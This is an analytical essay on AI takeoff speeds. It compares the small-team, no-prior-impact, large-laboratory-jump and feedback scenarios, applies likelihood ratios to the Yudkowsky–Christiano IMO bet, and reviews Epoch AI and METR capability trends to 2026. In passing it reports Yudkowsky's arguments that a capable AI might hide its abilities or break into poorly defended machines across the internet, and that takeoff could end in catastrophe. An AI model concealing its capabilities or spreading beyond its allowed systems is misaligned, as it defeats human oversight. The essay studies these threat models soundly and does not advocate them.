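# Which fast-takeoff scenarios AI progress to 2026 counts against, and which it leaves open

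## What "fast takeoff" means and the different scenarios it covers

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, where much of the debate has taken place, describes the end point as a system capable enough to control the fate of civilization. The length of the transition therefore matters beyond computer science. A *fast takeoff* lasts months or less. For decades, researchers have predicted a fast takeoff, but they have proposed quite different mechanisms for it.

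Meanwhile, AI has improved fairly smoothly, with most new systems beating their predecessors by about as much as the earlier trend would suggest. Whether this refutes a prediction of sudden takeoff depends on what the prediction implied about the years *before* takeoff. Some predictions implied that those years would look very different from recent ones. Others implied a smooth run-up, or nothing in particular about those years, so smooth progress can hardly refute them.

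### The size of a step and the speed of progress

Writers on takeoff often merge two questions. The first is whether AI capability ever leaps, all at once, by what would have been several years of progress at the earlier rate. Such a leap is a *jump*, and progress is *continuous* if no step is much larger than expected from the recent trend. The second question is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

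AI progress can end in a fast takeoff without any sudden jump. Suppose the quality of AI systems doubles in twelve months, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. The first ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take roughly four and a half years, and the next ten take less than six months. Yet each doubling is only a quarter faster than the one before, so a forecaster who expected each doubling to take as long as the last would be only slightly wrong each time.

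Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than its immediate neighbours but skiing down would still be very dangerous. His example is a model by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them, and another one to twelve months to reach AI far beyond human professionals. In his model, capability rises with *effective compute* (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms), and AI takes over a growing share of the research that raises it, so progress doesn't depend on any single discovery.

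The speed comes mostly from the number of AI workers. If 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumes that the easy gains run out and the work needed rises a hundredfold, to 4 million researcher-years, by the time AI matches people. But training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a developer could use a tenth of its training hardware to run about 100 million copies, each as productive as a person. Dividing the work among them gives a first doubling in about two weeks, though Davidson put it at roughly a month. This assumes that the copies can work in parallel and don't sit idle waiting for experiments or new chips. Alexander found that the model's "conservative" settings produce no explosion, even with those two assumptions restored to their usual values. Some of the model's dates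 also looked wrong early on (it expected the surge in AI investment around 2034), but it can still illustrate how progress could be both continuous and very fast, because that doesn't depend on the dates.

A jump in capability can also happen without a takeoff. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, was a real jump over earlier Go programs, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* grants, but no takeoff followed.

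Whether progress counts as continuous also depends on what you measure. The same essay imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but in the year it rises from 66 to 200, society changes completely. So smooth growth in measured capability doesn't rule out a sudden jump in AI's effect on the world.

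The customary labels add to the confusion. For years people called a gradual run-up like Davidson's a "slow takeoff", although it may take only a few years, and its last stretch only months. Other things equal, it even reaches human-level AI sooner than the "fast" alternative, because AI starts speeding up research before it reaches human level. Recent work still conflates speed with discontinuity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, lists the speed of capability gain among the open disputes and names AI's acceleration of AI research as the leading indicator for both rapid gains and "potential discontinuities". That seems right for rapid gains, but a discontinuity could also come from a new method found without AI's help, which this indicator would not predict.

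### From Good to Christiano

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument starts with a machine that already surpasses every human, and it does not depend on how capable earlier machines were.

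In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated how fast AI takeoff would be in a long series of blog posts, which they and colleagues later collected as a book. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades, with no single decisive moment. Yudkowsky expected the decisive period to last between hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson's view is dated in one respect, since he thought the first human-level AIs would be scanned and uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced faster than brain scanning.

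Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) makes the most compact case for speed. Human researchers improve technology, but the technology mostly doesn't improve their brains, whereas an AI that rewrites its own algorithms improves the intelligence doing the research. Yudkowsky thought this feedback loop would either peter out, as each improvement failed to yield further ones, or explode. Gradual growth at human speed would require exactly the right diminishing returns. One commenter objected that someone who disclaims quantitative prediction can't also rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems, since one can be unable to predict where an asteroid will go and still estimate how small a keyhole it must pass through to hit the Earth. Another commenter pointed out that in the simplest version of the equation, the growth rate can take any value, and no particular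 value separates slow from fast. This is a good objection, and later work has mostly focused on the size of the returns. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) discusses the returns on cognitive investment at length and has a separate section on whether an explosion would be local to one project or spread over many.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named three takeoff speeds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A three-month takeoff is therefore "moderate" for Bostrom but fast in the sense used here. Bostrom measures from the point when AI reaches human level, so his categories don't cover the years before it. He treated the growth of machine intelligence as the effort applied to improving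 it divided by its "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making it smarter. He called the point after which most of that effort comes from the system itself *crossover*. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and could not exclude a slow one.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) shifted the argument to the period before superintelligent AI exists. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contrasted a breakthrough within a small group, which he said futurists call "fast takeoff", with a continuous acceleration spread much more widely. He expected the latter mainly because a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody builds it first. A slightly worse version of extremely capable AI would already transform the world, and Christiano proposed to check this by how quickly world output doubles. The essay says early on that the main disagreement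 does not concern what happens once superintelligent AI exists. Yudkowsky and Christiano, who went through the essay section by section in September 2021, both expected change to be quick after that point but disagreed about what the world would look like just before it.

### The four variants

"Fast takeoff" now covers at least four scenarios. The last column of the table describes what follows each scenario's decisive event: the insight, the jump, the arrival of superhuman AI, or the point when AI does most AI research.

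| Mechanism | Prediction for the years before takeoff | Prediction for afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Small-team variant:** a small group with little compute finds an insight | Systems elsewhere stay well short of general human ability, however much money goes into them; the group's own system looks unimpressive | The group's system becomes superhuman in weeks, and nobody else has anything close |
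| **No-prior-impact variant:** superhuman AI arrives before weaker AI has changed the economy, because weaker AI is of little use or because something keeps it off the market | No noticeable effect of AI on output, work or investment; benchmark scores may rise smoothly all the same | The economic effects arrive together and late; the speed of further technical progress is open |
| **Large-laboratory jump:** a new method, or a threshold in capability, gives one well-funded developer years of progress at once | Nothing distinctive; progress may be smooth and AI already lucrative until the day of the jump | One developer is suddenly years ahead; further progress may be fast or ordinary |
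| **Feedback variant:** AI does AI research, and better AI does it better | Continuous progress, with AI doing a rising share of the research and perhaps some early acceleration | Doublings come faster and faster if the returns to research are high enough, and fizzle out if they are not |

The small-team variant makes the boldest claim about the years before takeoff. It needs the missing insight to matter far more than computing power, experience or money, because otherwise the large companies would already have made most of the progress and left the small group little to gain. Its defenders cite inventions such as the aeroplane. In the 2021 exchange, as Astral Codex Ten retells it, Yudkowsky argued that the Wright brothers built the first aircraft that flew, not a failed one with four times the wingspan. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, restated this kind of view in 2025. In another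 part of Christiano's conversations with Yudkowsky, the two agreed that secrets can exist in neglected fields, but Christiano thought that in an industry as large as machine learning or semiconductors, a small idea rarely has a big impact without a great deal of further work.

Economic data are more direct evidence about the no-prior-impact variant than benchmark scores are. Yudkowsky gave two reasons why AI could improve smoothly without affecting the economy or being noticed by the public until the end. Regulators can keep a working product, such as the self-driving car, off the market for years, and an AI with plans of its own might hide how capable it has become.

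The large-laboratory jump is harder to test because it is compatible with almost any history. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of arguments from the technology research group AI Impacts, reports that large jumps appear to be rare in general. It then covers reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be an exception, such as humans achieving far more than other hominids despite the short evolutionary distance between them. Bostrom's chapter describes another possible source of a jump, in which a machine reaches human level and then reads everything people have written. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why such a machine would not have read most of the internet earlier, when it was less intelligent. Language models did read it earlier, so this source of a jump had largely gone before any of them reached human level.

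Under the feedback variant, we would expect smooth progress before takeoff. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so the acceleration should start small. In Yudkowsky's 2008 version, progress accelerates more sharply once an AI understands AI theory well enough to rewrite the textbook. Even a sharp acceleration changes the rate of progress rather than its level, and a record that ends before the acceleration cannot show it. Yudkowsky therefore warned in *Hard Takeoff*, "Our present life is no good indicator of things to come."

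Scenarios are easier to sort than people, because one person may argue for several. In a single post, Yudkowsky calls self-improvement the most important reason to expect a hard takeoff, then gives others. He says the difference between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence. An AI running on a thousand processors might also break into poorly defended machines across the internet, and even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster, that would be a large gain. Computers already run so much faster than neurons, he adds, that getting the theory right could produce a huge jump by itself. If large companies with enormous data centres build the first human-level AI, the scenario in which it emerges on a modest cluster will have failed, but the argument from self-improvement will be unaffected. Bostrom's chapter likewise includes both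 a last key insight and a feedback loop.

Christiano's position is also hard to classify. He argued the gradualist side in 2021 but still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He also expected AI that can develop better AI to lead to runaway growth of a kind no economy has yet seen. Smooth AI progress up to 2026 fits his account of the period before that growth.

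## How a smooth trend can count against a takeoff scenario

An observation counts against a hypothesis only if some rival hypothesis made that observation more likely. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If you think a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, your odds are 1:1. If it then lands heads, the likelihood ratio is 2, because a two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time. Multiplying your old odds by this ratio gives 2:1 in favour of the two-headed coin. A single tails would have ruled out the two-headed coin. An observation equally likely under both hypotheses, such as the day of the week, would have left your odds unchanged.

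Evidence can falsify a takeoff scenario, weaken it, or leave it untouched. It *falsifies* a scenario if it would be impossible under that scenario. For example, one paying customer would falsify a prediction that nobody would pay for AI before it became superhuman. Evidence *weakens* a scenario if it was possible under that scenario but less likely than under the alternatives. It leaves a scenario *untouched* if it was equally likely under the alternatives. Weakening is the usual result. Christiano (2022) wrote in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post about his bet with Yudkowsky, "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined."

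A scenario is hard to weaken if it makes no predictions about the years before takeoff. If smooth and uneven progress are equally likely under the scenario, a smooth record has a probability of 50%. That probability can be at most 100% under a rival scenario, so a smooth record can shift the odds toward the rival by at most a factor of two. A smooth record barely changes the odds between the feedback variant and gradualism, because a smooth run-up is expected under both.

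A long record is also weaker evidence than its length suggests. Someone might think a decisive insight has a 5% chance of arriving each year and will have no effect until it does. On that view, ten years without the insight have a probability of about 60%, and mostly show that it didn't come early. The same ten years would be certain if no such insight existed, so they favor that possibility by a factor of only about 1.7.

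### A worked example

This example uses three scenarios and invented numbers. In the first, a sudden insight produces a fast takeoff. In the second, progress is smooth until AI research done by AI produces a fast takeoff. In the third, progress is gradual throughout, with no fast takeoff. The updated probability of each scenario after a smooth record is its prior times the probability of a smooth record under that scenario, divided by the sum of these products for all three scenarios, which is 0.62 here.

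| Scenario | Prior | Probability of a smooth record | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden insight | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 10% |
| Feedback | 30% | 0.8 | 0.24 | 39% |
| Gradual | 40% | 0.8 | 0.32 | 52% |

The smooth record lowers the probability of a fast takeoff, by either route, from 60% to 48%. Sudden insight loses two-thirds of its probability, and feedback rises from 30% to 39% only because it receives part of that loss. The odds of feedback against gradual progress stay at 3:4, because the smooth record doesn't favor either one over the other.

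Only the ratios between the probabilities in the third column matter, so halving all three wouldn't change the result. The 0.2 affects the result most. It assumes that if insights mattered so much, earlier and smaller insights would already have made progress uneven. Someone who thinks that only the last insight comes suddenly might say 0.5, and would still put a fast takeoff at 55%. If sudden insight were incompatible with a smooth record, the probability of a fast takeoff would fall to 43%. A smooth record couldn't lower it further, because it doesn't help distinguish feedback from gradual progress. That would take other evidence.

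The result also depends on the priors, including how a person divides the 60% between the two routes. With 50% on sudden insight and 10% on feedback, the same record lowers the probability of a fast takeoff to 36%, but only to 57% with 10% on sudden insight and 50% on feedback. So two people who start with the same probability of a fast takeoff can disagree widely after seeing the same evidence, without either having made a mistake.

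### An estimate of 2:1

Published estimates of these ratios are rare, but *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) includes one in its discussion of the small-team variant. Byrnes, who still finds that variant plausible, complains that most alignment researchers regard it as somewhere between extremely unlikely and "already falsified".

Ryan Greenblatt disputed the second description in a reply under the post, linking to his essay *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He thinks the small-team scenario is very unlikely (he gives a strict version of it about 3%) but not falsified. He argues that it makes almost no prediction about investment in earlier AI systems, whereas a more continuous takeoff predicts a great deal. Investment has been massive, so he has shifted somewhat towards the continuous view, by a factor of roughly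 2:1.

How far a 2:1 likelihood ratio against the small-team variant lowers someone's probability depends on their prior. Someone who gave the variant 10% has odds of 1:9, which become 1:18, or about 5%. A prior of 50% falls to 33%. A prior of 95%, or 19:1, becomes 19:2, which is still about 90%. As Greenblatt says, an update of this size makes little difference to somebody who was already very confident. Moving that person from 95% to below 5% would take nine independent pieces of evidence of the same strength, and successive years of heavy investment are not independent, because after seeing one such year, people on both sides expect another.

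Greenblatt doesn't derive the 2:1 ratio, but it is about what you would get if the small-team variant gave massive investment a probability of 40% and the continuous view gave it 80%. The ratio looks reasonable given what the two sides said before the money arrived. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a world with hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars invested in AI, Yudkowsky was only mildly sceptical that it would come about, according to Astral Codex Ten. If he had firmly ruled it out, his view should lose much more than a factor of two. Greenblatt notes that Yudkowsky did predict that there would be no early economic effects, which is a bolder claim than making no prediction about them.

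### The Olympiad bet

An estimate made after the event is open to hindsight bias, because it's easy to believe that your own side expected what happened. Registering a prediction in advance avoids this problem, but Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding one they disagreed on. Both expected steady growth, though Yudkowsky expected it to end in a sudden, deadly catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten points out that the two scenarios would look the same until then.

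Yudkowsky suggested several events he thought more likely in Christiano's world than in his own: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training a single model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he expected the dangers of AI to reach a crisis before anyone spent $10 trillion on one model. He was happy to bet on economic growth, but Yudkowsky could collect on that bet only when the end of the world was already near.

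They did find a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students with six problems over two days. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limit of four and a half hours a day. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally problem 6, and Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

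Some of the bet's terms stayed vague for years. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", which could include a system finished after that year's contest. In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold, Christiano said he would settle the bet by how a system built before the 2025 contest performed on it. A company could not make a hundred full-length attempts and report the best one, and partly correct solutions would not count. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

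In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores on the IMO problems. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered and that the IMO certified its result. OpenAI tested its model itself and had three former medallists grade the proofs. Each system solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, a round-up by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. A later comment under Christiano's post says the Manifold market resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

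Yudkowsky therefore won, and the likelihood ratio is 16% divided by 8%, or 2:1 in his favour. Christiano had worked this out in advance and called it one "bit" of credit, meaning a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% to 84%, or about 1.1:1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano stood to gain less because both men thought gold unlikely.

This ratio compares two forecasters, though, not two takeoff scenarios. Christiano first wrote that somebody who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice his weight. A commenter thought this was far too strong and suggested a factor of 1.05, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. He pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas people want to know whose model of AI is right. His own estimate had also changed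 a lot without any news about AI. He first thought gold was well over five years off, then raised his figure within a week after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs.

Christiano also said beforehand that a gold medal would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment, and that there was hardly any earlier trend to extrapolate. He still planned to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from perhaps 30% to 50% if an AI won gold. That moves the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, so he was treating gold as about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it wasn't. His reason was that an early gold would suggest that social factors and engineering effort set the pace of takeoff, rather than the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning. He added that he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of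 the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

Even the smaller update looks too large given which problems the systems solved. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems the systems solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the one they failed to solve was rated 50. Two months earlier, Google had announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30, and in 2024 its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. Epoch AI concludes that the gold medals showed no clear new ability but did show better reliability, since each system had to submit a single proof per problem and made no logical errors in five of them. A problem of intermediate difficulty would have been more informative, because the contest had none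 between what AI could already solve and what was far beyond it.

Some evidence does suggest a jump. Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that the result came from recently developed techniques and surprised even many researchers at the company. The systems were also general language models writing ordinary prose proofs, while AlphaProof was built for mathematics. But Google reached the same score at the same contest by a somewhat different approach, and the year before, with more time allowed, it had scored 28 points, just one problem fewer. The result doesn't look like a jump when two companies reached it together and one of them had already come that close.

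The bet was about how fast AI would progress. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano said that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Rapid continuous progress and a sudden jump would both produce a gold medal, so the medal is very weak evidence for one over the other.

### Reinterpretation after the fact

Critics of fast takeoff can object that if a scenario's defenders respond to every smooth year by saying they expected it, no evidence before takeoff will ever count against them. The objection is fair when someone implied that early progress would be uneven, saw that it wasn't, and then dropped the implication. That person should accept that the failed prediction makes their scenario less likely.

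Steady economic growth before any takeoff can't count as a failure of Yudkowsky's view, because he predicted it before most of the record existed. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. He reasoned that the economy tends to return to its trend after most disturbances, and that only something as drastic as an AI building its own nanotechnology would push it off for good. Christiano's criterion was that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky was happy to argue that no such four-year doubling would happen, so he will have been wrong if one does.

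He also made the matching complaint against gradualists, that after any kind of fast takeoff, somebody will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. Before the first nuclear pile in Chicago went critical, there was an almost critical pile, but only an hour earlier. Astral Codex Ten recounts a similar dispute over the GPT language models. Matthew Barnett pointed out that the models had mostly continued the existing trend on Penn Treebank perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern answered that nobody could tell in advance from the perplexity scores at which score a model would become useful.

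If people can always find a smooth measure afterwards, finding one is nearly certain under every scenario, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the finding barely favors any scenario over another. A smooth record is better evidence when somebody chose the measure beforehand and it would have had a real chance of jumping under a rival scenario. This is a reason to prefer results on benchmarks already in wide use over curves drawn later to fit the history.

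Christiano answered that he would predict gradual change in whatever Yudkowsky considered important, whether money, jobs or benchmark performance. If Yudkowsky thought these were all the wrong measures, he could propose another, and if he couldn't, Christiano was sceptical. I think Christiano is right that declining to name a measure is a disadvantage. If a scenario makes no distinctive prediction about the early years, evidence from those years can't count much against it but can't support it either, so belief in it has to rest on other arguments. Alexander compares the situation to walking down a gentle slope for a thousand miles. There may be a cliff just out of sight, and Yudkowsky can point to past cliffs such as the step from chimpanzees to humans, but the slope so far gives no reason to expect one.

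## How smooth measured AI progress has been

How smooth AI progress has been depends on how one measures it. Most of the debate draws on two series of measurements. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score per model. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by itself. Both series rise fairly steadily from 2023 to 2026, except in late 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

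### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and most benchmarks are useful only for a few years. Early models all score close to zero, later ones all score close to full marks, and the benchmark can't rank the models in either group. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining benchmarks together, with a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out. They give each model *m* a capability *C*, each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assume that

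score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the benchmark has a steep slope, a small gain in capability around that point turns near-total failure into near-total success.

A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models took both sets. The equation doesn't fix the zero point or the size of the unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI's abilities. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the capability estimates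 onto a smooth line.

These are some of the models that set a new record on the index, from Epoch AI's table:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
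| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch AI has since scored GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026, at 167. Between o1 and Claude Fable 5 there were eleven new records, and the largest step was 3.2 points. The intervals for recent models are about six points wide, so the index can't reliably detect a step of two or three points.

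### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has a more natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how it works and reanalyse the data. METR wrote 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and timed professionals doing them, typically with about four attempts per task. The average time of the successful attempts is the task's "human time". For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid timings and used an expert's value instead. Each AI then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve for the probability *p* that it succeeds on a task of human time *t*:

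log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. How long the AI itself takes doesn't matter.

GPT-4, from 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes. METR first estimated about 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and later revised that to about 12. The series ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its longest tasks take only about 30 hours. The last point is therefore closer to a lower bound than a measurement.

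On the chart's logarithmic scale, every doubling looks like an equal step, but Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings are harder than others. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A small gain in ability can therefore make a system's time horizon jump across most of that range. METR's simpler curve mostly hides such jumps. Nguyen and Fithian's direct plot of ability, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, so METR's chart may be a better record of ability than of task length.

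The two series mostly agree. Ho and colleagues could predict a model's time horizon fairly well from its capability score (R² = 0.85). Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of the horizon, according to the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, writing on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026.

### How large the largest steps were

Dividing a step by the yearly rate of progress before it gives the size of the jump in years. A six-point step is nine months of progress at 8 points a year, but less than five months at 15. Epoch AI gives roughly these rates for the periods before and after April 2024. The two largest steps between record-setting models since GPT-4 came in the second half of 2024. The table compares them with the largest step between o1 and Claude Fable 5.

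| Step | Points | Time between releases | Months of progress at 15 points a year | Months of progress at 8 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview | 5.8 | 12 weeks | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| o1-mini to o1 | 6.0 | 14 weeks | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, both steps together | 12.7 | 26 weeks | 10 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro (2026) | 3.2 | 7 weeks | 2.5 | 4.7 |

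OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day, and o1-mini scored slightly higher, which would make the first step 6.6 points.

For the 2024 steps, 8 points a year is the better baseline. The rate of 15 points a year starts in April 2024, so it includes both steps and would make them look smaller. For the 2026 step, 15 points a year is the right baseline because that rate was already established.

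Even the 8-point rate is uncertain, because Epoch AI extended the data back to December 2021 to estimate it and warns against relying much on scores from before 2023. Progress in those years was also uneven. GPT-4 scored about 13 points more than a mid-2023 version of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and then the record barely moved for almost a year. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by 3.8 points in fifteen months, or 3 points a year. At that rate, each of the 2024 steps equaled about two years of progress. But the interval for GPT-4's score is so wide that the true rate over those months could have been anywhere from zero to 7 points a year. Starting the count just after a large step also makes the following period look slow.

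Nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate for each of the two steps, with a large margin of error. The interval for o1-preview alone allows a first step of 2 to 9 points. There is also a good case for counting the two as one step, since both came from the same company and the same new approach. Counted that way, the arrival of reasoning models produced about nineteen months of progress in six months, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 fifteen weeks later. For comparison, a three-year jump at the current rate would be more than 40 points, about the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

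Steps have been smaller since then partly because companies release models more often. Models broke the record four times in the fifteen months after GPT-4 and eleven times in the eighteen months after o1. More frequent releases split the same yearly progress into smaller steps, so typical step size isn't good evidence of smoothness unless one also looks at the time between releases.

### The change of slope in 2024

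Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the speed of frontier progress and found one in April 2024, after which capability grew 1.95 times as fast. This was just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration. In tests on simulated data with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none.

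Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results on four measures of AI ability, then checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these three best. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. In a later update of the ECI data, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the analysis can't establish whether progress is still speeding up.

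A bend in a trend makes a forecast wrong more slowly than a jump does. If progress speeds up from 8 points a year to 15, a forecast based on the old rate takes a year to fall 7 points behind, whereas a 7-point jump would put it that far behind immediately.

Epoch AI's best fit contains both a bend and a jump, and the April 2024 date may obscure the jump. That date is five months before the first reasoning model came out, possibly because a bent line without a gap has to start climbing early to pass through scores that rose suddenly in September and December. No model without reasoning passed o1-mini until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so o1-mini was about five months ahead of the older approach. By the same comparison, at 6 points a year, o1 was about a year ahead.

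Growth in the time horizon also sped up, but estimates of how much vary. Epoch AI dates the change to October 2024 and estimates a 40% speedup. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, compares METR's original doubling time of seven months with about three and a half months for models since 2024, which means the horizon grew about tenfold a year instead of threefold. Commenters disputed how much of this change was lasting. On the stricter 80% horizon (the length of task that an AI completes four times out of five), one saw stagnation after GPT-4, a quick rise with reasoning models, and then a return to the old growth rate from a higher level. Another thought that measurement noise had inflated the latest figures for the 50% horizon.

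The post predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that the gains came from rapidly expanding *reinforcement learning*, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and that companies can't keep expanding it so fast once it takes up much of their computing power. The ECI showed no slowdown by mid-2026, rising at about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

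### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, but did not release it to the public. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reviewed the evidence that spring. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months. Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos, but an outside conversion of Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale gave about 161, roughly on trend. Todd adds that 161 is probably a little high, because Anthropic had tied its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

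Todd guessed that the two indices disagreed because Anthropic's index has more coding and more multi-step tasks that an AI does on its own. A commenter replied that both results come from the same Anthropic data, and that the conversion only allows comparison with other companies' models.

If so, much of the dispute is about whether to measure Mythos against Anthropic's trend or the whole field's. Mythos scored 161, six points above Opus 4.6, a jump of about five months of progress at 14 points a year. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 158.6 in March, so a month later Mythos raised the overall record by only about two months of progress, which is close to an ordinary step for the field. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored slightly higher.

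A trend based on one new point also depends heavily on where it starts. Anthropic calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by 4.3 if it began with Opus 4.6.

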